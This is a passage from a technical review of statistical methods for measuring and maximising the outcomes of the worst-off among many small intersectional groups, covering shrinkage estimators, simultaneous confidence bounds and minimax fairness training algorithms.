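The observed variance between groups is too high by the average sampling variance. With 100 groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 0.8 in each, the sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, so an auditor would expect a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points between groups with identical true accuracy. The auditor can correct for this by estimating the average sampling variance and subtracting it, a method William Cochran introduced for another purpose in 1954.

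Lum and colleagues then found that the bootstrap, the usual way of putting an uncertainty interval around the corrected figure, brings the bias back. The bootstrap draws new samples, with replacement, from the people in the data and recalculates the measure each time. These samples contain the original sampling error plus a second round of sampling error, so the researchers subtract roughly twice as much. They tested this "double-corrected" measure on 100 simulated groups. The table shows how often a nominal 95 percent interval contained the true variance.

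| True performance | Group sizes | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Their real example uses the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, with census records for 48,842 people. Although the dataset is large, many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one person. The researchers looked at the true positive rate, the share of high earners the model correctly identified. The uncorrected intervals indicated that this rate varied by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero variation.

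The uncorrected result was weak evidence because noisy estimates almost always show some variance, and an interval around that variance will exclude zero even for a model that treats all groups equally. The corrected result does not establish equal treatment either. American Indian and Eskimo people, one of the dataset's categories, made up only 0.9 percent of the test data, so a real disadvantage for them could easily go undetected.

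This correction does not work for the minimum. The bias in the variance depends only on the standard errors, which an auditor can estimate from the data, but the bias in the minimum also depends on how far apart the true averages are, which the auditor is trying to find out. Van Hasselt cites proofs that, for normal and many other distributions, no estimator of the largest true mean is unbiased for every possible set of means, and the same holds for the smallest. Methods that use data from related groups can reduce the error but cannot remove it in every case.

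Some measures are biased even before anyone takes a minimum. In their paper on *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn against comparing subgroups by expected calibration error. This measure sorts predictions into bins and averages the absolute gap between the predicted and actual rates in each bin. Sampling error also creates gaps, so a smaller group tends to look worse calibrated than a larger one even if the model is equally well calibrated for both. Searching for the worst-calibrated group would add the bias from selecting the worst group to this one.

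### How many subgroups are large enough to assess

An auditor can avoid many false alarms by requiring statistical significance before calling a group disadvantaged. But in small groups the test has low power, meaning a low probability of detecting a real difference of a given size.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how extreme the results for a small group must be before a test at the 5 percent level finds that its rejection rate differs from everyone else's. If 30 percent of the population is rejected, a group of 10 needs at least 6 rejections. If half the population is rejected, it needs 9. When the overall rejection rate is 90 percent, even rejecting every member of a group of fewer than 35 people is not enough. At that rate, 35 rejections in a row would happen by chance about 2.5 percent of the time, and 10 in a row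 about 35 percent of the time. Moore faced much the same difficulty in her case against Hughes Helicopters, where there were too few Black women for the figures to prove anything.

A group can also have less usable data than its size suggests. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that only patients who have a disease count towards the rate at which a model detects it. If a group has 300 members and 10 percent of them have the disease, that rate is based on 30 people. They tested an audit procedure on synthetic data for 16 diseases, with patients grouped by 15 attributes such as income and insurance. The size of the gap between groups correlated moderately with how often an attribute produced significant results (rank correlation 0.56). Dividing each gap by the smallest gap the audit could have detected raised the correlation to 0.78. Significant findings therefore depended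 partly on how much data was available, and an audit that finds nothing may have had too few people.

*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) is a larger study of real patients. It compares two models that predict deaths in intensive care, on data from more than 250,000 admissions, about 50,650 of them in the test set. For each of 158 subgroups chosen in advance, it measures how much the two models differ in their ability to rank patients who died above patients who survived, and combines this difference with the subgroup's death rate into a single index. The index measures severity-weighted disagreement between models rather than utility, but the shortage of data in small subgroups would affect a study of utility in the same way.

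He could calculate the required sample size for 156 of the subgroups, and 57 of them, or 36.5 percent, were large enough. The share was 75 percent for groups defined by one attribute, 31.3 percent for combinations of two and zero for combinations of three. These figures probably make intersectional analysis look more feasible than it is, because he included a combination of two attributes only if it had at least 50 patients in the training data.

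The subgroup with the highest index, cardiac patients aged 80 or over, had 581 patients, which was still too small by the study's standard. The ranking was also unstable. Adu Bonsu compared the subgroups' ranking in the test data with their ranking by the models' disagreement in a separate part of the data, and found a rank correlation of 0.032, essentially none. The second ranking left out the death rate, which may explain some of the mismatch, but he takes the result as a serious limitation.

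In simulations from the same study, with 25 patients and no true difference between the models, the procedure reported a difference 60.6 percent of the time. The confidence intervals were more reliable, as nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value 91.4 percent of the time with 10 patients and 94.5 percent with 50.

That coverage applies to a subgroup chosen before seeing the results. Choosing the most extreme subgroup afterwards makes the usual interval less reliable. In simulated data, *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026) found that an unadjusted lower bound for the effect in a selected subgroup held only 86.6 to 91.8 percent of the time, below its nominal level in every setting. The effect estimate was too high by 0.076 to 0.122 on a log scale. An auditor who reports an ordinary interval for the worst-off of 1,024 cells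 makes the same mistake, except that the estimate tends to be too low. The error is probably larger, since there are more subgroups to choose from and fewer people in each.

### The wrong group and the wrong policy

Because small groups have noisier estimates, they tend to have the lowest ones, whether or not they are badly off. In the earlier example of one group of 9,900 people and ten groups of 10, suppose the large group is truly the worst off, with an average of 0.65, and the small groups all average 0.70. The large group has the lowest estimate only if all ten small groups have estimates above about 0.65, which happens in roughly 5 percent of samples. In the other 95 percent, the designer would direct help to a group of ten people instead of the 9,900 who need it more.

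Measured minima from different groupings are not comparable either. Lum and colleagues give the example of an auditor assessing a text classifier across 15 age groups and 40 languages. If people are spread evenly over the groups in each case, the classifier will tend to look more unequal by language than by age, even if its true performance varies equally across both. For the same reason, its measured minimum will tend to be lower across languages.

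A larger sample also increases the measured minimum on average, even if the policy stays the same. In the example with 1,024 cells, increasing the sample from 10,000 to 40,000 people halves the standard error and raises the expected measured minimum from 0.44 to 0.57. A designer who tests two policies on samples of different sizes can therefore rank them in the wrong order. If a second policy gave every cell 0.60 instead of 0.70, and the designer tested it on 40,000 people, its measured minimum would average 0.47, which is higher than the 0.44 expected for the better policy tested on 10,000.

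Using the same people and groups for both policies helps but does not solve the problem, because the bias also depends on how much utility varies between individuals. Suppose both policies are measured on the sample of 10,000, but individual utilities have a standard deviation of 0.25 under the first and 0.10 under the second. The measured minimum of the second policy is then about 0.60 − 3.25 × 0.032, or 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the first. A designer who followed the measured minimum would choose the second policy, which makes every cell worse off by 0.10. Training can go wrong in a similar way when an algorithm adjusts for apparent disadvantages that are only noise, which *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls fairness overfitting.

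## Estimating the utility of small groups more reliably

When a larger sample is too expensive, some methods can make better use of the data a designer already has. Shrinkage, structured regression and Bayesian models improve the estimate of a small group's utility by using data from people outside the group. Confidence bounds and hypothesis tests show how far off the estimates could be, without changing them.

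### Shrinkage and multilevel models

Shrinkage replaces a group's sample average with a compromise between that average and a prediction based on the group's attributes. Statisticians developed it for surveys that are large overall but include few people from some areas. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, apply the standard version, the Fay–Herriot model, to AI systems. For group i, the estimate is

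$$\hat\theta_i=\gamma_i z_i+(1-\gamma_i)\,p_i,\qquad \gamma_i=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d_i}$$

where z_i is the sample average and d_i its sampling variance. The prediction p_i comes from a regression fitted to all the groups together, and σ² is the variance of the groups' true averages around their predictions.

Suppose 10 people in a cell have an average utility of 0.44, and the regression predicts 0.70. If individual utilities have a standard deviation of 0.25, the sampling variance of the average is 0.25² / 10 = 0.00625. If true averages typically differ from their predictions by 0.05, σ² is 0.0025 and the weight γ is 0.0025 / 0.00875 = 0.286. The estimate is therefore 0.286 × 0.44 + 0.714 × 0.70 = 0.63. With 1,000 people and the same sample average, the weight would be 0.98 and the estimate 0.45.

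The designer has to estimate σ², usually by taking the spread of the sample averages and subtracting the spread that sampling error alone would produce. In the earlier example of 1,024 cells that all had a true average of 0.70, this subtraction would give an estimate of roughly zero. Every cell's estimated average, including the lowest, would then be close to 0.70.

When the true averages do differ, the lowest shrunken estimate tends to be too high. Shrunken estimates are more accurate on average than sample averages, but they vary less than the true averages do. Suppose the true averages of 1,024 cells have a standard deviation of 0.05 around 0.70, and each cell has 10 people in the sample. The lowest true average is then about 0.54, while the lowest sample average is about 0.40 and the lowest shrunken estimate is about 0.61.

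If the model is correct, 0.61 is still the expected true average of the cell with the lowest estimate. To estimate the lowest true average across all cells, the designer can use the model to simulate many complete sets of plausible true averages, record the lowest value in each set, and average those values. In this example, the result is about 0.54.

Researchers in public health use a related method called MAIHDA. This multilevel model gives each intersectional group its own deviation from what its attributes predict, then shrinks that deviation. *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes* tested several methods on 192 simulated groups. In smaller samples (5,000 people would give 26 per group), measuring each group separately worked poorly. A model with only the separate effects of the attributes was more accurate than most alternatives, but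 not more accurate than MAIHDA. In larger samples, with around 260 people per group, all the intersectional methods except one based on decision trees outperformed this model.

*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) found a similar advantage in simulations of medical treatments. Every shrinkage model had lower overall error than separate estimates. The shrinkage models also identified the worst-off subgroup in 63 to 67 percent of runs, compared with 51 percent for separate estimates. But stronger shrinkage increased bias and made the confidence intervals less reliable. For the worst-off subgroup, the intervals contained the true effect 82 to 93 percent of the time in one type of model and 73 to 81 percent in another.

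Evaluators of AI systems have started to use these methods because they face the same shortage of data. *DEPART* (2026) uses a hierarchical model to compare language models across languages, where many combinations of language and benchmark have only one trial. Kawano and colleagues first adjust each group's average with easily obtained predictions, such as another model's grade for every conversation, and then shrink the result. They tested this on a benchmark and on conversations with a deployed system. They knew every true outcome in both tests, and their estimates were more accurate than unshrunk ones.

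None of this corrects for an unrepresentative sample. In another experiment, Kawano and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated the responses they got from language models, and sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of others. The resulting bias persisted as the sample grew, and 95 percent intervals contained the true value much less than 95 percent of the time.

### Structured regression

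Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, estimate a cell's performance as a sum of effects. Each attribute value has an effect, such as one for being Hispanic, and each cell also has an effect of its own. The regression can include other features too, such as the average number of hospital visits in the cell. If Z_a is the sample average of cell a, σ_a² its sampling variance and μ̂_a the regression's estimate, the method minimises

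$$\sum_a\frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}\big(\hat\mu_a-Z_a\big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$$

where the θ_j are the effects. The second term, known as a lasso penalty, pulls the effects towards zero. When λ is 0, the estimates equal the sample averages, and when λ is very large, every cell gets the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, which tests different values on parts of the data left out of the fitting.

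The researchers tried the method on records of diabetes patients from 130 American hospitals. They trained a model on a quarter of the records to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They treated the other 73,988 admissions as the whole population and divided them by race, age and gender into 32 cells, so they knew the true figure for each cell. They then drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions from this population. In a sample of that size, a quarter of the cells had fewer than 10 observations and nearly half had fewer than 25.

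The researchers compared structured regression with four other methods on six measures, including accuracy and the false negative rate:

- **Separate averages** use only the data from each cell.
- **The James–Stein estimator** shrinks every cell by the same proportion towards the overall average.
- **Empirical Bayes** uses the weighting formula above, with an overall average as the prediction for every cell.
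- **Model-based metrics** is a Bayesian method that models the scores an AI system produces.

For cells with at most 25 people, structured regression, James–Stein and empirical Bayes all had much lower average errors than the other two methods. Structured regression tended to be the most accurate of the three, but the differences were small, and empirical Bayes was slightly better in larger cells. Most of the improvement therefore came from shrinkage of some kind, and the more detailed regression added little. But structured regression had the advantage of reliable confidence intervals, which were up to 20 percent narrower than those for separate averages.

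These results are averages over cells, so they do not show how well any of the methods estimates the lowest cell. The false negative rate is calculated only from patients who returned to hospital, and Herlihy and colleagues concluded that their samples were too small to tell whether it differed between groups.

### Bayesian estimates for empty and nearly empty cells

A Bayesian estimate combines the data with a prior, which is a distribution that represents what the analyst assumes before seeing them. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, used Bayesian models to measure fairness when combinations of attributes have little data, and tested them on census records and on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. The simplest version uses a Dirichlet prior, which in effect adds α imaginary people with each possible outcome to every cell. For a decision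 with two outcomes, the estimated acceptance rate is

$$\frac{\text{accepted}+\alpha}{\text{people in cell}+2\alpha}$$

| Cell | α = 1 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the sample | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 person, rejected | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 10 people, 2 accepted | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 people, 200 accepted | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The choice of α barely affects the last two rows, but it determines which cell appears worst off. When α is 1, it is the cell of 1,000 people, and with either smaller value, it is the cell with one person. In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, Molina and Loiseau (2022) object to the method because, they argue, α almost entirely determines the lowest estimate when every cell is small. The empty cell always gets 0.50, so the estimate can't show that a group fares worst if nobody from that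 group is in the sample.

Molina and Loiseau acknowledge that Foulds and colleagues also proposed more elaborate models, which perform better in practice but have no guarantees. A regression would replace the empty cell's 0.50 with a prediction based on the cell's attributes. That is usually a better guess, though it still contains no evidence about how the attributes combine.

### Whether shrinkage hides intersectional effects

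The main objection to these methods is that they can erase the combined effects that Crenshaw described. When a subgroup's utility differs from what its separate attributes predict, statisticians call the difference an interaction effect. Shrinking the subgroup's estimate towards that prediction makes the effect look smaller.

In the earlier four-cell example, this could change the choice of policy. Policy 1 gives 0.90 to two large cells and 0.50 to two small ones, AW and BM. Because all the marginal groups average 0.82, a regression on the two separate attributes predicts 0.82 for AW. Suppose a sample of 100 people includes 10 from AW and reproduces the true averages exactly. With the weight of 0.286 from before, the estimate for AW is 0.286 × 0.50 + 0.714 × 0.82 = 0.73. Policy 2 gives everyone 0.70, so maximin over the estimated cell averages would select policy 1, which leaves AW and BM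 at 0.50.

The designer in this example went wrong by assuming that interactions were small. Herlihy and colleagues' empirical Bayes formula estimates the spread between cells from the data, and here it would give AW's sample average a weight of 0.85. The estimate for AW would then be 0.53, and the designer would choose policy 2.

*SureMap*, a method by Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, published in 2024, estimates the size of interactions separately from the size of the other effects. With two attributes, sex and age, the average of group g is

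$$\mu_g=\theta_g+\tau_{0}\,\zeta+\tau_{\text{sex}}\,\zeta^{\text{sex}}+\tau_{\text{age}}\,\zeta^{\text{age}}+\tau_{\text{sex,age}}\,\zeta_g$$

where θ_g is a starting value and each ζ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. All groups share the first draw, groups of the same sex share the second, groups of the same age share the third, and the last belongs to g alone. If the data suggest that interactions are large, τ for sex and age together is large, and the cells keep more of their own averages. Khodak and colleagues choose these values by minimising an estimate of the total error that does not require knowing the true averages. They found that the method was always competitive with earlier ones and clearly better in some intersectional settings. It became more accurate still when it used summary results from other organisations evaluating the same AI model.

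This answers the objection when many cells have interaction effects. It works less well when only one does, because *SureMap* uses a single value of τ for all the interactions between the same attributes. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* describes a similar danger in MAIHDA, using an imaginary study of 384 groups in which the attributes' separate effects explain all but one. Summary measures in that study would suggest there were no interactions.

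Suppose that exceptional group's average utility is 0.30 below its prediction, and every group has 10 people. The variance of the interactions is only 0.30² / 384, or about 0.0002, so even a designer who estimates it correctly would give the group's own deviation a weight of about 4 percent. The estimate would be only 0.01 below the prediction. With 1,000 people in each group, it would be 0.24 below. A lasso penalty preserves a few large effects better, because it subtracts a fixed amount from an effect instead of a fixed proportion. In Herlihy and colleagues' version, however, it subtracts 100 times as much from a cell's own effect when the cell has 10 people as when it has 1,000.

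Studies have found isolated interactions. In *Socioeconomic differences in body mass index in Spain*, the separate effects of social characteristics explained 86 percent of the variation between intersectional groups, and interactions explained the other 14 percent. Few groups had significant interaction effects, but one group's was relatively large. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), which deals with educational assessments, reports that heavy shrinkage increased the error for very small groups when the borrowed data differed from the group.

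It is also hard to tell whether the data support an interaction. Herlihy and colleagues examined five commercial speech recognition systems using 4,282 recordings from only 105 people. When they treated the recordings as independent, they found strong evidence of an interaction between race and gender (p < 0.001). But after they averaged each person's results, the separate effects of race and gender were enough to explain the differences. They concluded that there was evidence for separate effects, but that an interaction might still exist.

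Their tests on artificial data also gave mixed results. When they built in an interaction between age and race, the test detected it (p = 0.002). But the test also indicated an interaction (p < 0.001) in data where the outcome depended only on patients' number of diagnoses.

### Bounds that hold for every group at once

Simultaneous bounds hold for every group at once with 95 percent confidence, so they remain valid for a group selected because its result was extreme. The simplest way to get them is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of groups. For 1,024 cells, this widens the margin on each side from 1.64 standard errors to about 3.9.

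In the earlier example of 1,024 cells with a true average of 0.70, the lowest sample average was about 0.44, with a standard error of 0.08. The ordinary upper bound for that cell is 0.57, which wrongly implies that the cell is worse off than the others. The Bonferroni upper bound is 0.75, which is consistent with the true average of 0.70. But the Bonferroni lower bound is 0.13, so the designer would know only that the true minimum was probably between 0.13 and 0.75.

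Wide bounds can still detect an effect that shrinkage hides. In the example of 384 groups, the exceptional group was 0.30 below its prediction, or about 3.8 standard errors. A Bonferroni test of each group against its prediction would detect this gap slightly more than half the time.

The Bonferroni correction is valid for overlapping groups but can make intervals wider than necessary. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, instead use the bootstrap, which accounts for the overlap. They measure how far each group's average loss exceeds a chosen target and compute lower bounds on this excess that hold for all groups at once. One version gives tighter bounds for the largest groups, while a rescaled version gives useful bounds over a much wider range of group sizes. The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it becomes exact only as the sample grows, so it is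 least certain for the smallest groups.

Sutariya and Petersen's *meval* toolbox reduces the number of tests more simply, by having the user set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. It then compares each group with people who differ from it on every attribute, so women under 25 are compared with everyone who is neither a woman nor under 25, which leaves out young men and older women. It also applies a refinement of the Bonferroni correction. When Sutariya and Petersen tested a skin cancer classifier, its accuracy differed significantly between groups, but its ability to rank malignant lesions above benign ones did not. They attributed the differences in accuracy mainly to how common malignant lesions were in each group.

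A designer may also want a single corrected estimate for the group that came out lowest. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, developed a correction for clinical trials that search for the subgroup a treatment harms most. Applied to a minimum, it works as follows:

1. Randomly reweight the people in the sample, which changes all the group averages together.
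2. Find the lowest group under the new weights, and record how far the reweighting moved that group's average.
3. Repeat this many times and take the average movement as an estimate of how much bad luck lowered the original minimum.
4. Subtract this average movement, which is negative, so the corrected estimate is higher.

León and Anderson proved that this method removes most but not all of the bias. For independent groups of equal size with the same true average, their formula implies that it removes about 71 percent. In the example of 1,024 cells, it would raise the estimate from 0.44 to about 0.62, still below the true 0.70. If one group is far enough below the rest, the method corrects slightly too much.

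### The optimist's and the pessimist's tests

Himmelreich and colleagues ask whether a model performs at least as well as some threshold c for every group. Their optimist presumes that it does until the data show otherwise, while their pessimist presumes that at least one group is below c. Both calculate the same interval for each group,

$$m(G)\pm1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(G)\,(1-m(G))}{n_G}}$$

where m(G) is the model's measured accuracy on group G and n_G is the number of people in it. The optimist calls the model unfair if the upper end of any group's interval is below c. The pessimist calls it fair only if the lower end of every group's interval is above c. The table shows how a single group would fare with c at 0.70.

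| People | Accuracy | Interval | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.85 | Fair | Unfair |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.59 to 1.01 | Fair | Unfair |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.57 to 0.63 | Unfair | Unfair |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.82 | Fair | Fair |

With 1,000 people, the two tests disagree only if measured accuracy is between about 67.6 and 72.3 percent, but with 10 people they disagree whenever the model is right about five to eight of them. The result for a small group therefore depends mostly on which presumption the auditor starts with.

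The formula for the interval is also unreliable for very small groups. If the true accuracy is exactly 0.70, the model has a 15 percent chance of being right about at least nine people in a group of 10, which would satisfy the pessimist, although the intended error rate is 5 percent. If a group has one person and the model gets that person wrong, the interval has no width and the optimist calls the model unfair. The Wilson interval, which *meval* uses for accuracy, has an upper end of 0.73 in this case, so the optimist would not call the model unfair at a threshold of 0.70.

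Having many groups affects the two tests differently. The pessimist can wrongly approve a model only by misjudging a group that is truly below c, and adding other groups does not make that more likely. But good models become very hard to approve. If a model is 95 percent accurate in each of 1,024 cells, and each cell has 10 people, about 88 cells will fail the pessimist's test on average. The optimist needs a correction for multiple tests, which Himmelreich and colleagues largely leave aside. Without one, a model with 80 percent accuracy in every cell would have, on average, six or seven cells that appeared to fall below 0.70.

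Each test can also produce a score, the highest c at which the model would pass as fair. The pessimist's score is the lowest of the groups' lower bounds, so a tiny group can determine it. In one of Himmelreich and colleagues' datasets, a group of one person set the score at −0.11, and in a credit dataset, a group of two set it at 0.12.

The optimist's score has the opposite weakness, since an organisation can make its model look fairer by not collecting data on groups it serves badly. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect in 18 datasets by varying how much of the lowest-scoring group's data they included. The score generally rose as they added data, but they also trained the model on that data, so improvements in the model may have hidden the effect.

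An auditor can instead withhold a verdict when a group is too small. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calculates the smallest disparity that an audit can detect at each group size, and describes a "no-power zone" where the data are too few to reject the hypothesis that a model is fair. The test he developed with colleagues uses a standard large-sample method for big groups and a Bayesian method with a Dirichlet prior for small ones. Withholding a verdict is reasonable in an audit report, but a designer who has to choose a policy cannot leave the question undecided.

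## Training a policy for the worst-off among very many groups

A designer who can estimate each group's utility still has to find the policy that maximises the lowest one. Most algorithms for this solve a series of ordinary training problems, changing the groups' weights each time. With intersectional groups, there can be too many weights to track and too little data on each group.

### A game between a learner and a regulator

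Diana and colleagues treat training as a game between two players. The learner chooses a model that minimises a weighted average of the group errors, and the regulator then raises the weights of the groups on which that model does badly. Their algorithm, MinimaxFair, has four steps:

1. Set each group's weight λ_k to its share of the population. If the groups do not overlap, the first model then simply minimises overall error.
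2. The learner finds the model h_t that minimises the weighted error Σ λ_k ε_k(h).
3. The regulator multiplies each weight by exp(η ε_k(h_t)), where η sets the size of the adjustment.
4. After T rounds of steps 2 and 3, return all T models. Each prediction comes from one of them, picked at random.

Step 2 is ordinary training on weighted data. A person in group k gets a weight of λ_k divided by the number of people in that group, and someone in several groups gets the sum of these amounts. Diana and colleagues assume an oracle, a subroutine that always finds the best model for the given weights. One exists for linear regression. For classification, finding the model with the fewest errors is usually too hard, so they train on a smoother loss and regard the method as a heuristic.

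Suppose group A makes up 80 percent of the population and group B 20 percent. Model 1 has an error of 10 percent on A and 40 percent on B, while model 2 has an error of 30 percent on A and 20 percent on B. The learner starts with model 1. If η is 1, each round with model 1 multiplies B's weight relative to A's by exp(0.3), or 1.35. After five rounds B outweighs A, and the learner switches to model 2, which shifts weight back towards A more slowly. From then on, the learner uses model 1 in one of every four rounds. This mixture has an error of 25 percent on both groups, whereas the highest group error is 40 percent for model 1 alone and 30 percent for model 2 alone.

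The general guarantee has a short proof. Scale the weights so that they add up to 1, and let OPT be the lowest achievable value of the highest group error. The minimax model's error is at most OPT on every group, so its weighted error is at most OPT as well. The learner picks the best model for the current weights, so its weighted error can't exceed OPT in any round. A standard result about the update in step 3 says that, averaged over the rounds, the regulator does almost as well as if it had put all the weight on the group that turned out worst. With K groups and a suitable η, the difference is at most √(ln K / 2T). Therefore

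$$\max_k\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_k(h_t)\ \le\ \mathrm{OPT}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2T}}$$

The left side is the highest group error of the final mixture. To bring it within a tolerance e of the optimum, the algorithm needs

$$T=\frac{\ln K}{2e^2}$$

rounds. With 1,024 cells and e = 0.05, this is about 1,390 rounds. With 2^30 cells, which is what 30 binary attributes produce, it is about 4,160, only three times as many. However, the regulator would have to calculate more than a billion group errors and weights in every round.

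This is the standard formula for equal starting weights. If the weights start at the population shares, as in step 1, and the groups do not overlap, ln K becomes ln(1/p), where p is the smallest group's share. A group with 0.001 percent of the population would raise the requirement to about 2,300 rounds. The tolerance matters more, since reducing it from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies the number of rounds by 25.

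Diana and colleagues' relaxed rule, which minimises overall error subject to a limit on each group's error, has a much weaker guarantee. The regulator adds to a group's weight in proportion to how far its error exceeds the limit, instead of multiplying the weight. The number of rounds that they prove sufficient is

$$\frac{1}{4e^2}\left(\frac{1}{e^2}+2K\right)^2$$

For 1,024 cells and e = 0.05, the guarantee requires about 600 million rounds. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the number required grows with the square of the number of groups instead of the logarithm. This growth is a disadvantage when there are many tiny groups, because the relaxed rule can stop such a group from deciding the policy for everyone.

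### Why more computing does not help the smallest groups

These guarantees concern errors on the training data. Diana and colleagues' bound on the difference between the minimax error in the sample and in the population, mentioned earlier, holds with probability at least 1 − δ and is on the order of

$$\max_k\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)+d\,\ln n_k}{n_k}}$$

where n_k is the number of people from group k in the sample and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. The number of groups appears only in a logarithm.

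If we ignore the bound's unspecified constant and set d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.10 for 1,024 groups when the smallest has 10,000 people. Increasing the number of groups to 2^30 without making any of them smaller raises the bound only to 0.11. If the smallest of the 1,024 groups has 10 people, the bound is 1.8. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1.8 gives no information about how the model will perform on new members of that group.

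The algorithm generalised well in experiments with large groups. On a dataset of internet connections, the highest group error was 0.22 percent in training and 0.29 percent on new data. Despite this small gap, the group with the highest error was different on the new data. Diana and colleagues defined groups by categories such as race, sex, occupation and season, so the experiments did not test the algorithm on thousands of intersectional groups.

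### Finding the worst-off group without listing every group

A designer who compares only cells can skip the empty ones, and a sample of 10,000 people can fill at most 10,000 cells. Conjunctions matter once the designer sets a minimum group size, and they are harder to list. Thirty binary attributes define about 206 trillion conjunctions, and each person belongs to more than a billion of them.

Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, avoid the list by giving the regulator an oracle that searches for the worst-off group. Kearns and colleagues had earlier used a similar game to make classifiers treat many subgroups alike. Eaton and colleagues study policies that make a sequence of decisions, such as where to send disaster relief. Each decision occurs in a state, which might be a neighbourhood, and earns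 a reward. The reward counts for every group to which the state belongs, so group g's value is

$$V_g(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}r(s_t,a_t)\,g(s_t)\Big]$$

where r is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, and g(s_t) is 1 if the state belongs to the group and 0 otherwise.

The learner solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which rewards for the weighted groups count for more. When there are few enough states to list, the regulator does the following in each round:

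1. It adds up the rewards that each state has received so far.
2. It adds a random amount to each state's total.
3. It asks the oracle for the group whose states have the lowest combined total.
4. It puts all the weight on that group.

Without the random amounts, the regulator could switch back and forth between groups in a way the learner could exploit. Eaton and colleagues prove that a certain number of rounds is sufficient, and this number depends on the number of states and the logarithm of the number of groups.

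When there are too many states to list, the regulator adds noise to a small set of test profiles instead. For any two groups, the set must contain at least one profile that belongs to one group but not the other. Suppose every group is an intersection of some of d basic groups, such as "women" and "disabled people". Then d profiles are enough, each belonging to all the basic groups except one. The profile that is missing from "women" belongs to every intersection except those that require being a woman, so the d profiles together distinguish all the intersections.

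To cover all conjunctions of 30 binary attributes in this way, the designer would include both values of each attribute, which gives 60 basic groups. Some test profiles would then count as both men and women, but they are only inputs to the oracle and need not describe real people. For conjunctions, Eaton and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method comes close to the optimum in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with d, with the logarithm of the number of groups and with the precision required. The 60 basic groups have 2^60 possible intersections, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 42.

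The guarantee assumes that both oracles work. The regulator no longer has to keep a list of groups, but searching for the worst-off conjunction could take a very long time, and Eaton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on doing this efficiently. The solution is also a random mixture of policies, so it protects groups only on average. If one policy gives everything to the first group and another gives everything to the second, a coin toss between them treats the groups equally in expectation but leaves one of them with nothing. Eaton and colleagues therefore describe a variant for one-off decisions, in which a surplus under one policy cannot make up for a shortfall under another.

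Their experiment used a simpler algorithm, called fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past choices. It is certain to reach the optimum eventually, but can take exponentially long in the worst case. They tested it on a small artificial network in which a policy moves from node to node or stays where it is. They divided the nodes into three groups by number of connections. Each step earned 0.1 at a node in the least connected group, 0.2 in the middle group and 0.3 in the most connected group.

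Without a fairness requirement, the best policy goes to a highly connected node and stays there, which gives the other two groups almost nothing. When the researchers required an average reward of at least 0.04 per step for every group, the algorithm met the requirement after a few rounds and continued to meet it. Meeting it requires spending at least 40 percent of the time in the least connected group and at least 20 percent in the middle one, which limits the total reward to about 0.20 per step, down from 0.30. The three groups do not overlap and are easy to list, so the experiment did not test the part of the method designed for intersectional groups.

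### Total reward and average reward

Eaton and colleagues' V_g is a group's total reward, not its average per member. Suppose 900 people get a utility of 0.5 each and 100 people get 0.9 each. The totals are 450 and 90, so a rule that maximises the lowest total would prioritise the 100 people, although each of them is much better off. Even if they all had the maximum utility of 1, their total would be only 100, and they would still count as the worst-off group.

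In the network experiment, for example, the middle group consists of a single node, which has to receive as much reward as each of the other groups. Ignoring travel time, the policy that maximises the lowest group total gives each group about 0.055 reward per step and spends 27 percent of its time at that one node.

Intersectional groups make the problem worse because so many of them are tiny. An empty group has a total of 0 under every policy, so if the group class contains one, the lowest total is always 0 and every policy gets the same score under the objective.

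The same oracle could in principle enforce a minimum average reward, c. The designer would subtract c from each member's reward, making a group's adjusted total negative exactly when its average was below c. This would remove the bias towards helping small groups, but it could leave them with little protection. If a group with 0.1 percent of the population has an average 0.5 below c, its shortfall averages only 0.0005 across the whole population. An algorithm that stops at an approximate solution could leave a shortfall that small uncorrected.

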